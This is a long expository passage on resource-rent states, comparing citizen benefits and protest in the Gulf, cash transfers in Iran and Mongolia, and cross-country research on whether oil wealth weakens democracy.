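Qatar is the extreme case. In *Refinancing the Rentier State*, Gengler, Shockley and Ewers (2019) put the country's 2018 oil and gas income at more than $175,000 for each of its roughly 350,000 citizens. Qataris get free education, health care, water and electricity. They can also hope for a government job, a plot of land, and allowances for marriage and other needs.

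Government jobs are the least obvious kind of transfer. Beblawi observed that civil servants in the oil states usually thought their main duty was to be in the office during working hours. A salary for light work is partly a payment for being a citizen, but because it looks like a wage, it may be easier to accept in a society where people are expected to work.

The benefits don't reach all citizens equally. In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, gave prominent families a stake in the new state by buying their land at prices largely unrelated to its market value. In Qatar today, according to Gengler and colleagues, people who want land must meet unclear requirements and appeal directly to the royal court. In Bahrain, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, a person's sect, tribe or descent can also affect what they get.

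Gulf benefits are therefore unconditional only in the sense that citizens don't have to work or look for work to receive them. Someone hoping for land or a senior job still has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the rulers. A government can't easily withhold free schooling or cheap electricity from one critic, but it can take away the critic's citizenship. Bahrain did this to 31 opposition figures in 2012, and Kuwait did it to several government critics in 2014. In August 2026 Kuwait's cabinet approved wider grounds for revoking citizenship, as reported in The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026). By then, according to Euronews, thousands of people had lost their citizenship in a campaign of withdrawals. The government says many of them had obtained it by fraud.

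Most residents of the smaller Gulf states are not citizens. In Qatar, nearly nine out of ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work but have no claim to the benefits. This is the reverse of the usual complaint about surfers, which is that they would receive payments without working. If Qatar had divided its 2018 oil and gas income among all its residents, each would have received about $22,000, compared with $175,000 if only citizens had shared it.

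Citizenship can itself produce an income. Beblawi describes the *kafil*, or sponsor, a citizen who lends his name to a foreigner's business in return for a share of the proceeds. During a stock market boom, Kuwait's government allotted each citizen shares in new companies, and people who didn't want their shares sold the right to buy them, handing over their citizenship certificates as proof. Recipients of universal basic capital would be tempted to sell their rights too, unless the law forbade such sales.

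Each new citizen adds to the number of people sharing the benefits, so existing citizens have a reason to keep others out. *Sharing citizenship* (Shockley and Gengler, 2023) examines how far economic competition and fears about culture explain Qataris' views on admitting newcomers. The U.S. Supreme Court did not allow Alaska to pay newcomers less, but no court in the Gulf has imposed a similar rule.

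### Money and protest in 2011

The Arab uprisings of 2011 tested whether benefits keep people quiet. In January, Kuwait's emir granted every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, and free basic foods for more than a year. The grants officially marked a set of national anniversaries. Stateless people in Kuwait, who did not get the money, protested in February to demand citizenship.

The grant didn't satisfy all citizens either. That year, newspapers reported large unexplained deposits in the bank accounts of members of parliament, and many Kuwaitis suspected that the government was buying votes. In November, protesters forced their way into the parliament building and called for the prime minister, a member of the ruling family, to resign. He did twelve days later.

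Nobody can know whether the protests would have been larger without the grant. But they count against the idea that people ignore public money when it didn't come from their taxes, because Kuwaitis paid no income tax and were still angry about corruption. They may have thought of the oil money as theirs, as most Alaskans do.

Saudi Arabia spent far more. King Abdullah announced about $37 billion of benefits in February 2011 and another $93 billion in March. Together they came to nearly $7,000 per citizen, spread over several years. The money was for 500,000 homes, a minimum wage for government employees, two extra months' pay and 60,000 new jobs in the Interior Ministry. Activists had called for a "day of rage" on March 11, but almost nobody turned up in Riyadh.

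The timing makes it hard to credit the money with the protest's failure, since the second and larger package came a week afterward. Between the two packages, the government banned demonstrations and police filled the streets of the capital. But protests did take place in the Eastern Province, where many of the country's Shi'a Muslims live, and they continued after both packages. The Interior Ministry jobs were a benefit that also strengthened the police.

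In Bahrain, a cash payment did not prevent mass protests. The king gave every family 1,000 dinars, about $2,650, three days before the protests began. They ended only after Saudi and Emirati forces had entered the country.

### Gengler's survey in Bahrain

The American political scientist Justin Gengler had already found signs that the theory did not fit Bahrain. According to his article for MERIP, he carried out the first mass political survey of ordinary Bahraini citizens in early 2009, using a nationally representative sample of 435 households. Bahrain has a Sunni royal family and a Shi'a majority, and Gengler wanted to know whether people's politics followed their prosperity or their sect.

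If benefits win support, people who are satisfied with their finances should be friendlier to the government, whatever their sect. Gengler found this pattern among Sunnis, but economic satisfaction had no significant influence on the political opinions or behavior of Shi'a citizens. Many of them object that the royal family keeps Shi'a out of the army and police, which a higher income doesn't change.

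With 435 households divided between two groups, the survey could have missed a modest effect among the Shi'a. Sunnis who liked the government might also have described their finances more favorably because they liked it. But the finding fits well with the uprising two years later, when most of the protesters were Shi'a and the king's money did not deter them. Gengler and colleagues also cite the political scientist Jessie Moritz's interviews with more than 100 Gulf citizens who opposed their governments despite having the same reasons as everyone else to take the benefits and keep quiet.

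People also support these governments for reasons other than benefits. In later work for the Carnegie Endowment, Gengler argued that Gulf citizens who fear disorder will put up with a government that gives them less. After 2011 they could see wars in Syria, Libya and Yemen. If a ruler can win support by promising safety, a generous payment may matter less than the theory assumes.

### Why Oman built schools and Equatorial Guinea did not

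Some oil rulers give their people almost nothing. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea in central Africa. Both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents from 1995 to 2014, and each had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept control of the oil money.

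Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Without that threat, an oil ruler has little reason to pay for schools and clinics, since he doesn't need a productive economy to tax and educated people may challenge him. When an organized movement with mass support tries to take over the central government, welfare spending can draw supporters away from it. Oil lets the ruler pay for this without cutting the army or taxing his allies. He will usually prefer welfare spending to holding elections because it leaves him in charge of policy.

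Only some threats give a ruler reason to provide broad public benefits. Separatists want to leave the country, and better schools in the capital won't change their minds. Rivals within the elite can be dangerous too, but a ruler can buy them off individually.

Oman went through each step. After oil was discovered in the 1960s, Sultan Said refused to share the money. He blamed education for colonial revolt, telling British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". In 1968, 75 percent of his budget went to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. By then, rebels in the southern region of Dhofar had set out to free the whole country, and a second movement was organizing in the north. In July 1970 the sultan's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support.

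Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water systems within days. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Defense and security still took 45 percent of spending in 1975. By 1976 the government had defeated the rebels, but it kept providing the services, which supports Eibl and Hertog's view that welfare is hard to withdraw once people have it.

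British advisers had a large role in Oman, so the case might be unusual. Eibl and Hertog tested the argument on countries around the world since 1950. They used expert ratings to identify years in which a mass movement posed a substantial threat to the regime. For each threatened country, they used data from unthreatened countries to estimate what would have happened over the next 15 years without the threat, and compared this with what did happen.

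In oil-rich countries where a movement tried to take over the central government, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher than the estimate, and access to health care and education became more equal. Threats in countries without much oil produced no consistent improvement, and neither did separatist threats in oil-rich ones. The enrollment result rests on only nine oil-rich countries, and the effect appeared only when the movements were leftist. Countries that face rebellions may also differ from the rest in ways the method can't fully correct for, though Eibl and Hertog found similar results with a second method.

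On this account, Gulf rulers began providing benefits in response to people who could endanger them. Citizens had power first and got welfare because of it, which the usual theory leaves out. But they didn't necessarily gain any control over the government, and repression increased after threats of every type. The findings also suggest that people who pose no threat might wait a long time for a share of the rent. Eibl and Hertog did not test whether unthreatened oil rulers provide less than rulers without oil. Researchers have compared many countries to examine the separate question of whether oil generally makes countries less democratic.

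### Saudi Arabia taxes spending and pays citizens

After oil prices collapsed in 2014, the Gulf governments began to reduce subsidies and plan new taxes. If low taxes explain why citizens demand so little, higher taxes should make them demand more. In a Qatar University policy brief, Ashi, Gengler and Ewers suggested that a planned Gulf-wide value-added tax (VAT) of 5 percent was arguably a fundamental shift in relations between states and citizens.

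Saudi Arabia introduced a value-added tax on January 1, 2018, and raised it to 15 percent in July 2020. It also created the Citizen's Account, a monthly payment to low- and middle-income households to offset the rising cost of living. The newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that the first payment went out on December 21, 2017, before the tax began. Iran had made a similar trade of subsidies for cash in 2010, but paid nearly everyone.

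In November 2026 the program paid 3 billion riyals to more than 9.9 million people, about half of all Saudi citizens, according to Akhbaar24. The average family received 1,469 riyals, or about $390. A family would have to spend about 9,800 riyals a month on taxed goods before the 15 percent VAT exceeded this payment. Many poorer households therefore receive more than they pay in VAT, even if higher fuel and electricity prices offset some of the difference. Richer households and foreign workers pay the tax and receive nothing.

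When Saudis have complained about austerity, the government has responded with money. It cut public employees' allowances in 2016 and restored them in April 2017, after activists called for protests. In January 2018, days after the VAT began, the king gave public employees an extra 1,000 riyals a month. Neither episode led to an elected parliament or a public vote on the budget.

Openly demanding a say in government is dangerous. In September 2017, Saudi authorities arrested Essam al-Zamil, an economist who had questioned the official valuation of the state oil company. He was scrutinizing the government as an attentive taxpayer might, though Saudis did not yet pay VAT. The lack of protest since then could mean that people accept the tax, that the payments make up for it, or that they are afraid to protest. Press reports can't show which explanation is right. In October 2026, *Saudi citizens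 welcome new financial support measures* (Alhamawi, 2026) described the public response to another round of help, but people who disliked the measures had good reason not to tell a reporter.

The government also presents the Citizen's Account as a kindness. When the king extended the program to the end of 2027, the announcement credited "the sustained attention and care that the leadership provides to citizens", as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *King Salman Orders One-Year Extension of Citizen Account Program* (2026). Alaskans are used to thinking of their dividend as an owner's share, but people who receive a payment that the ruler renews out of kindness are expected to be grateful for it. They also have no legislature to blame if it stops.

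### Oman's income tax

Oman will go further on January 1, 2028, when it becomes the first Gulf country to tax personal income. The rate is a flat 5 percent on income above 42,000 rials a year, about $109,000 (Al-Farsi 2026, *The Personal Income Tax Law*). Someone with a taxable income of 50,000 rials would pay 5 percent of the 8,000 above that threshold, or 400 rials. The tax applies equally to Omanis and foreigners, and anyone who spends more than 183 days of the year in Oman owes it on worldwide income.

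Omani officials expect about 99 percent of the population to pay no income tax, so the tax will be a weak test of the theory. Those who do pay will include well-paid foreigners, who can't vote and are able to leave. The wealthy Omanis among them may already have private access to ministers, and so may have little need for a parliament.

Oman's VAT is a better test because it reaches almost everyone. The government introduced it at 5 percent in April 2021, and protests broke out in several towns the next month. The protesters mainly wanted work and an end to corruption, and the sultan promised up to 32,000 jobs. The old bargain seems to have continued after the tax. But the protests came during the pandemic, when many people had lost their jobs, so the VAT may have had little to do with them.

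The historical argument that taxation leads to representation assumes that rulers need taxpayers' cooperation. A European king had to persuade landowners to hand over their money. VAT requires less cooperation because shops collect it at the till, and a shopper can avoid it only by buying less. Gulf governments also still have oil money, so a tax strike would not bankrupt them. A Gulf government could probably raise a good deal from VAT before it had to offer anything in return.

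### What Qataris would give up

Gengler and colleagues tested Qataris' attachment to their benefits in two telephone surveys. In early 2016 they asked 812 citizens to imagine that the state had to cut spending. Each person heard two packages, each with two benefits picked at random, and chose which package they would rather keep. They did this three times. Pairing the benefits let people express an awkward preference without stating it outright. The table shows how including a benefit changed the chance that people chose the package.

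| Benefit in the package | Change in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Free education | +13 |
| Free health care | +9 |
| Free water and electricity | +8 |
| Government job opportunities | +4 |
| Land allotment | 0 |
| Social allowance | −6 |
| No taxes | −9 |
| Marriage allowance | −18 |

Freedom from tax was among the first benefits people would give up, although the theory treats it as the center of the bargain. They valued services above cash allowances. Gengler and colleagues think that people prefer benefits they are sure to get, because everyone can use a school but only some will get land or an allowance. But the benefits also differ in other ways, such as a marriage allowance coming once while schooling lasts for years, so the results can't show that guaranteed access was the reason. The list did not include a cash dividend for everybody, which might have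 ranked higher than the allowances.

A second experiment in the same survey covered government spending as a whole. Including health or education made people 17 or 18 percentage points more likely to choose a spending package. Including involvement in foreign crises made them 24 points less likely to choose it, and including international investments made them 10 points less likely. Qataris evidently had views on how their rulers used the gas money, although they paid no income tax and had no national parliament to represent them.

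In 2017 the researchers asked 788 citizens to choose the most acceptable way to close a budget deficit. A tax on goods and services came first with 30 percent, ahead of cuts to allowances (23 percent), charges for water and electricity (12 percent) and lower public salaries (7 percent). The interviewers did not offer "none" as an answer, but 27 percent gave it. Older and poorer people were the most likely to refuse. Among the richest quarter, 37 percent chose the tax, compared with 23 percent of the poorest quarter.

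Wealthier people may like a sales tax because it takes a larger share of a poor family's income than of their own. Gengler and colleagues think it more likely that wealthy Qataris expect to get more back through their connections. They also suggest that people would accept taxes more readily if citizens could oversee how the state spent the money, but neither survey covered oversight, so this is a guess. Qatar did not introduce the tax in 2018 as planned.

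### Kuwait's suspended parliament

Kuwait had the strongest parliament in the Gulf, and its citizens paid no income tax. Members could question ministers in public and hold votes of no confidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) observed that, under the theory, Kuwait should have become more autocratic as it grew more dependent on oil, and that its lively politics did not fit. Kuwaitis had secured a constitution and an elected assembly in the early 1960s, when oil already funded the state.

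Kuwait's parliament often used its power to defend benefits. It resisted new taxes and blocked a law that would have let the government borrow, while members pressed for higher salaries and for the state to pay off citizens' personal loans. Like the Alaskans who punished Governor Walker, Kuwaiti voters watched the government closely, but much of their attention was on what they would receive.

In May 2024 Kuwait's emir, Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The government has since passed laws by decree. A 2025 decree allowed it to borrow up to 30 billion dinars, which members of parliament had for years refused to approve. The government could therefore raise money without giving citizens a say in return.

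The crackdown continued in September 2026, when Kuwait's highest appeal court sentenced former members of parliament to prison and overturned the acquittals of 15 defendants, most of them former lawmakers, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kuwait Court Orders Imprisonment of Former MPs, Including Musallam Al-Barrak* (2026). Al-Barrak was a leader of the 2011 protests. The charges included "contesting the rights and authorities of the Emir". The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) called this a continued targeting of members of the dissolved assembly.

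If elections return, fewer people will be able to take part. A decree of August 2026 takes away naturalized citizens' right to vote or stand for parliament, according to Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026). In the meantime, Kuwaitis who object to a decision about their pay have no elected member to take up the complaint. In June, a committee of the Constitutional Court rejected an appeal by opponents of a Civil Service Commission pay decision, as reported in Arab Times' *Court axes pay appeal* (2026).

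## Iran and Mongolia: cash for everyone from oil and minerals

Iran and Mongolia are the closest national equivalents to Alaska's dividend. Both began paying nearly everyone in 2010, Iran to compensate for higher fuel prices and Mongolia because its politicians had promised to. Alaska saved part of its oil money for six years before it paid anyone. Iran and Mongolia had no such savings, and both soon spent more on the payments than they collected from the revenue meant to fund them.

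### Cash in place of cheap fuel

For decades, Iran's government shared out oil wealth by selling fuel to its people far below the world price. IISD's *Recent Developments in Iran's Energy Subsidy Reforms* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that these subsidies were worth $66 billion in 2009, the most of any country. That comes to roughly $900 a person, but a family with two cars got far more than a family with none.

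In December 2010 Iran's government raised energy and bread prices, in some cases twentyfold, and began paying people cash in place of subsidies. Iran was the first major oil exporter to cut its hidden energy subsidies substantially, according to *Iran–The Chronicles of the Subsidy Reform* (Guillaume, Zytek and Farzin, 2011). Each person received 455,000 rials a month, or about $45 according to Brookings' *Iran Subsidy Reform Amid Regional Turmoil*.

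Iran's cash transfer was a lot of money for most families. It reached more than 70 million people and equaled 28 percent of median household income per person (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, *Cash transfers and labor supply*, 2018). It would therefore have added 56 percent to an income of half the median and 14 percent to an income of twice the median. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no evidence that people worked less because of the transfer, except for young people with weak ties to the labor market.

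The government presented the cash as compensation for higher prices. It ran a publicity campaign and put the first payments into people's bank accounts before prices rose, then released the money on the day of the increase. It had reason to be careful, since protesters had burned gas stations in 2007 when it began to ration fuel. The cash made the reform more acceptable, according to Economic Research Forum's *Iran's Subsidy Reform* (2015).

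Iran could have presented the same payment as a share of the country's oil. Zytek, a former IMF economist, and Farzin, the official who ran the reform, describe it as replacing a hidden distribution of oil and gas rents with open payments to everyone. But Yeung and Howes (2015) point out in *Resources-to-Cash*, a study of Mongolia, that Iran never stated a link between the cash and its resource rents. People who own a share of the oil can expect more money when its price rises, whereas a claim based on the loss of cheap fuel lasts as long as fuel stays expensive, whatever the state earns abroad.

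Much of the money also came from Iranians themselves, who paid more for energy and got some of it back in cash. A dividend funded by a tax on AI services would work the same way.

As protests spread across the Middle East, Brookings suggested that the payments were distracting most Iranians from national politics. It described a crowd complaining about missing applications for the cash. However, the government had crushed a mass protest movement after the disputed 2009 election, which gave many people another reason to stay at home. Some opposition supporters still marched in Tehran in February 2011.

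### Why Iran kept paying the rich

The government had planned to leave out richer households. It sorted families into three groups based on their incomes and property, but so many disputed their classification that it decided to pay everyone who applied. The payments soon cost more than the price increases brought in. The Economic Research Forum concluded that such transfers should pay for themselves and not depend on the general budget.

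In 2014, President Hassan Rouhani's government asked people who didn't need the money to stop claiming it. About 73 million people applied, and only about 2.4 million declined. Two years later, parliament told the government to remove 24 million recipients, leaving it to choose which ones. The government did not remove them.

Officials had poor records of income, especially for shopkeepers and other self-employed people, so any list of the rich would have included some people who weren't rich. Rich households had also lost their cheap fuel, so if the cash was compensation, they had as good a claim to it as anyone. As in Alaska, people who lost money would also know whom to blame.

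Inflation cut the program's real cost instead, because the payment stayed at 455,000 rials for more than eleven years. At 20 percent inflation, which Iran often exceeded, a fixed payment loses a sixth of its real value in a year. That saves as much as removing nearly 12 million of 70 million recipients, without officials having to choose whom to remove. By early 2022, consumer prices had risen roughly tenfold, and 455,000 rials was worth less than $2 on the open market.

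Whenever the government wanted to withdraw another subsidy, it had to offer new money. In November 2019 it raised gasoline prices overnight by at least 50 percent and announced a further payment for about 60 million people. Protests spread across the country, and security forces killed hundreds. This time the money came after prices rose, rather than before as in 2010. That may have made people angrier, though the economy was also in a deep recession under American sanctions.

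In May 2022 the government ended a subsidized exchange rate for food imports. It replaced the old payment with 4 million rials a month for each person in the poorest 30% of the population and 3 million for most others. It finally excluded the richest 10%, but only while raising payments to most other people at least sixfold.

By 2026 the government also relied on an electronic food coupon, the *kalabarg*, which people could spend only on listed goods. Republika's *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (2026) reported that the government was preparing larger coupons in October, during an American blockade. *Iran Regime’s Unfulfilled Food Voucher Promises Leave Millions Facing Exclusion* (Miller, 2026), published on a website hostile to the government, reported that the increase was late and that stricter rules might exclude 15 million people. In November the same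 website reported that the government had started a credit scheme tied to future welfare payments (Hakam, 2026, *Iran Turns to Advance Payments of Welfare Benefits*).

A coupon with a fixed value in rials loses value just as the cash did. Radio Farda reported that a member of parliament complained to the government about this. He said that instead of raising the coupon's value, officials had expanded the list of eligible goods from 11 to dozens, including bottled water in some places.

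### Mongolia's parties outbid each other

Universal payments in Mongolia, a democracy of about 3 million people, began as election promises. In 2004, with a mining boom approaching, the Democratic Party promised 10,000 tugriks (about $8) a month for every child. Its main rival, now called the Mongolian People's Party, offered 500,000 tugriks to newlyweds and to parents of newborns, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia’s Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments*. The two parties had to form a coalition, which paid 3,000 tugriks a month for children in poor families and extended this to all children in 2006.

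The election promises were much larger in 2008. The Democratic Party offered every citizen 1 million tugriks, about $855, and called it "The Resource Share". The People's Party objected that the country could not afford this, then promised 1.5 million as a "motherland gift". Neither party explained where the money would come from. Yeung and Howes put the cost of the larger promise at 65 percent of Mongolia's yearly output.

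One name suggested an owner's share and the other a favor. The parties formed another coalition after the election, and their government eventually paid the money under the name "gifts and shares".

A fall in copper prices delayed the payments, and the IMF made an emergency loan conditional on ending cash transfers that did not target the poor. But prices soon recovered, and in November 2009 parliament passed a law creating a Human Development Fund. Mongolian economists had studied the funds of Alaska and Norway, according to Brookings' *Mongolia's Quest to Balance Human Development in Its Booming Mineral-Based Economy*. Unlike those funds, Mongolia's started paying almost at once. The law let it save and spend, with no limit on either.

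| Period | Cash per citizen, in tugriks | How much of the cost mining revenue covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 120,000 | Slightly more than half |
| 2011 | 252,000 | Less than two-fifths |
| January to June 2012 | 126,000 | About half, over the whole year |

The fund made up the difference with loans and with money that mining companies paid in advance. Ivanhoe Mines paid $100 million in connection with Oyu Tolgoi, a huge copper deposit that was not yet producing. In 2012 the state coal company, Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, transferred $310 million to the fund, which left the company technically insolvent. It had to borrow to keep operating, and it had to agree to sell coal in advance at a heavy discount.

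The payments were based on the election promise rather than on revenue. When they fell behind schedule in April 2010, people protested until the government agreed to a timetable. It would provide the promised 1.5 million tugriks by 2012, with 500,000 in cash and the rest in benefits such as tuition fees and housing deposits. The cash payments in the table total 498,000 tugriks.

Yeung and Howes take the protests as a sign that people are more likely to hold a government to account when they expect a dividend. The protesters got paid on time and also won a commitment to more transparent reporting. But they did not get the government to manage the money prudently, since the fund kept borrowing for two more years.

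### Why the payments ended in 2012

By late 2011 parliament had banned promises of mineral-funded cash from election campaigns, and the leaders of the main parties had signed agreements to obey the ban. Each party had learned that the other would match its offers, so neither could expect to gain much by promising more. The universal payments stopped after the June 2012 election, and from October only children received money, at 20,000 tugriks a month.

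The fund closed with debts of 1.071 trillion tugriks, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute. That was about 380,000 tugriks per citizen, or three-quarters of the cash each had received. A new savings fund, the Future Heritage Fund, inherited the debt and could not start saving until 2019.

The payments had greatly helped the poor while they lasted. Yeung and Howes estimate that in 2011 they added 70 percent to the consumption of the poorest tenth of Mongolians and 5 percent to that of the richest tenth. About 34 percent of people were poor that year, and without the payments 47 percent would have been. The estimate assumes that people spent all the money and worked as much as before.

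Even so, Mongolians preferred other uses for mining wealth. In polls of 1,200 people by the Sant Maral Foundation, the share choosing direct payments fell from about 20 percent in 2008 to about 10 percent in 2014. By 2014, state investment and long-term spending on things like health and education were each about four times as popular as direct payments. The pollsters asked how to use the money, so someone who preferred schools might still have thought the cash fair.

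In interviews and focus groups, Mongolians told Yeung and Howes that the country could not afford the payments and that the "free money" discouraged young people from looking for work. In every interview, someone claimed that some recipients spent the whole payment on alcohol. Yeung and Howes had no data to support this. Many Alaskans suspected the same of their neighbors without turning against the dividend. The borrowing probably did more to discredit Mongolia's scheme, because people could see that the economy was in trouble while the government kept giving out money.

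### Shares that only the government could buy

Mongolia also tried a form of universal basic capital, giving each citizen 1,072 shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi in 2011. Citizens could not sell the shares to one another, but the government repeatedly took them back in exchange for benefits. Just before the 2012 election, older people gave up their shares for 1 million tugriks in cash. Before the 2016 election, anyone could trade a third of their shares for about 300,000 tugriks.

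About 1.08 million people kept all their shares, and in 2020 the company paid each of them a dividend of 96,480 tugriks, or $34. The Natural Resource Governance Institute says the shares brought more scrutiny to the company. A "1,072 shares" movement demanded open shareholder meetings and detailed information on the company's performance. But the state still held almost 85 percent of the company and made the important decisions.

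The ban on campaign promises was easy to get around. A 2019 election law barred parties from promising citizens "gifts, shares, or their equivalents" from mineral revenue but did not mention dividends. In May 2020, a month before an election, the government announced that it would raise the child payment from 20,000 to 100,000 tugriks a month. It plausibly cited the coronavirus pandemic, but the timing also suited the governing party.

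### Named accounts under the 2024 law

The Parliament of Mongolia's *On National Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2024) divides mining money among three funds. The Future Heritage Fund saves part of the royalties for later generations. A Development Fund pays for public projects with half of the extra revenue from unexpectedly high mineral prices, but only when the budget is in surplus. An Accumulation Fund receives the dividends on a stake of up to 34 percent in each mining company that the state partly owns. It records an equal amount for each citizen in an account in that citizen's name.

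The law replaces cash with accounts that people can use only for health, education and housing. It entitles them to a share of whatever dividends arrive, not a fixed sum. According to Shuud.mn's *2030 онд иргэн бүрт ₮10 сая хуримтлагдана* (2026), each account held about 175,000 tugriks, or $50, in early 2025, and nobody can withdraw the money until 2030.

The government has already used the fund to help finance housing loans, starting with 500 billion tugriks in 2024. Surenkhuu, in *Law on the National Sovereign Wealth Fund and Its Implementation*, warns that it did this without an independent board or detailed rules, and sees little difference from how earlier funds operated. Borrowers benefited first, although everyone's account shows the same entitlement.

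In 2026, Mongolia's government expected 3 trillion tugriks in dividends from Oyu Tolgoi in 2027, or nearly 860,000 per citizen. It proposed a one-time law to spend 2 trillion of this on energy and education, spend a further sum on other projects, and put only the remainder in the Accumulation Fund. The opposition Democratic Party argued that this would divert money meant for citizens' accounts, as Shuud.mn reported in September.

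The government also asked citizens online, and 95,621 answered. Of these, 58 percent wanted to receive the money through the Accumulation Fund as support for health, education and housing, and 26 percent wanted the fund to save it. The government cited these answers when it withdrew the bill on October 23, according to Mongolia's public broadcaster, MNB. The respondents were volunteers and made up less than 3 percent of the population, so they may not represent the rest. But the accounts gave the respondents something specific to defend, much as Hammond hoped the dividend would in Alaska.

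### Compensation and campaign promises

In both countries, people soon treated the money as something the government owed them, though neither government had to persuade them that they owned a fund. Iranians felt owed because they had lost cheap fuel, and Mongolians because they had been promised the money. Mongolians protested over late payments within months of the first one, before they could have come to depend on a regular income. The Mongolian polls suggest that people can feel strongly entitled to payments without believing the policy is wise.

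Politicians in both countries tried to take credit. Iran's clerics screen presidential candidates, but those allowed to run still compete for votes. In 2005 Mehdi Karroubi promised every adult 500,000 rials a month and unexpectedly came third, with about 17 percent of the vote. In 2017 Ebrahim Raisi promised to triple the cash for the poorest and lost to Rouhani. Candidates could gain attention by offering a new payment, but a president who inherited one had to fund it and got little thanks for continuing it.

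Iran's payment lasted longer than Mongolia's, but inflation consumed its value because the authoritarian government, fearing unrest, left the amount unchanged. Mongolia's elected parties openly agreed to end their country's payment. That decision was easier to see and debate, though people lost the income sooner. With a saved fund like Alaska's, neither government would have had to find new money every month. Both could still have spent the returns on something else, as the Mongolian government tried to do with the Oyu Tolgoi dividend in 2026.

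## Oil revenue and accountability, across countries and among Brazilian towns

The governments of the Gulf, Iran and Mongolia all lived partly on resource money, but their histories can't show how they would have behaved without it. Researchers have therefore compared many places that have oil with places that don't, to test the resource curse, the hypothesis that natural resource wealth harms growth, democracy or public services. Studies of democracy compare whole countries, and their results conflict. Two studies of corruption and public services in Brazilian towns come much closer to isolating the effect of the money.

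### Oil and democracy in 113 countries

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured oil wealth as fuel exports divided by GDP, and scored each government from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic). He tested whether oil wealth predicted a country's score five years later, after allowing for its earlier score, its income, the share of Muslims in its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

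Oil predicted lower scores. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports equaled about 45 percent of GDP, would lose 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits rentier state theory, because farming employs many people and brings the government little rent.

The loss was greater in poor countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people finds enough oil to export $10 billion worth a year. In Ross's model, its score falls by 0.93 points if income was $800 a person before the discovery, but by only 0.16 points if income was $8,000. He noted that large discoveries seemed not to have harmed democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

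Ross also tested several explanations. The best-known is that oil hurts democracy because oil governments don't need to tax. If so, the effect of oil should shrink once the model takes taxes into account, and it shrank by 17 percent. The effect of taxes was brief, since tax levels from two or three years earlier made no significant difference. Taking government spending into account reduced the effect of oil by 7 percent, and military spending, which might pay for repression, by 6 percent.

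The biggest problem for Ross's result is that oil no longer had a significant effect when he compared each country only with itself at other times, a finding he reports in a footnote.

### Following one country through time

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, mainly compares countries with their own pasts. Kuwait and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, including religion, neighbors and how each became a state. A researcher can allow for some of these differences but can't measure them all, and any of them might explain why Kuwait is less democratic. Comparing Kuwait with its own past removes every difference that stays constant over time.

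Haber and Menaldo collected data going back to 1800. According to *The Big Oil Change*, a reply by Andersen and Ross (2014), Haber and Menaldo found that higher resource income went with less democracy in only 8 of the 53 oil- or mineral-reliant countries they studied. It went with more democracy in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

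An invented example shows how both sides could draw opposite conclusions from the same history. Suppose an oil country scored 20 out of 100 for democracy in 1970 and 30 in 2000, while a country without oil went from 40 to 70. Someone who compares the two countries in 2000 finds the oil country 40 points behind and concludes that oil badly damages democracy. Someone who follows only the oil country sees it gain 10 points while earning oil money and concludes that oil is harmless.

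Neither has measured the effect of oil. The oil country was already 20 points behind in 1970, perhaps for reasons unrelated to oil. But it also gained 20 points less than the other country over the next 30 years. If the two countries would have changed by the same amount without oil, then oil reduced the oil country's gain by 20 points. Nobody can check that assumption directly, because nobody can see how the oil country would have changed without oil.

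Andersen and Ross mainly criticize the 53 histories for having no comparison group. This criticism applies less well to the rest of the study, because Haber and Menaldo also compared oil producers with neighbors that had little oil, and they still found no resource curse.

### The nationalizations of the 1970s

In the second part of their reply, Andersen and Ross argue that a dataset starting in 1800 consists mostly of years in which oil could not have mattered. No country produced even $100 of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) until 1918, and only four did so in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

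Even in oil-producing countries, foreign companies kept most of the rent until governments began to seize their assets or renegotiate their contracts. Seizures peaked between 1973 and 1976. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. If oil harms democracy by making rulers rich, the harm should appear only after this change.

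They used Haber and Menaldo's own data to calculate how often countries became democratic. The table shows the percent chance that a country became democratic in a given year.

| Period | Under $100 of oil per person | Over $100 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 | 0.74 |

A dictatorship with a 3.70 percent chance of becoming democratic each year has about a 53 percent chance of doing so within 20 years, compared with about 27 percent for one with a yearly chance of 1.56 percent.

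The rate for all oil producers hardly changed after 1980, while the rate for other countries more than doubled. Dictators with oil survived a period in which many others fell, and a study that follows only countries with oil can easily miss this contrast. Oil doesn't seem to have made countries more authoritarian than before.

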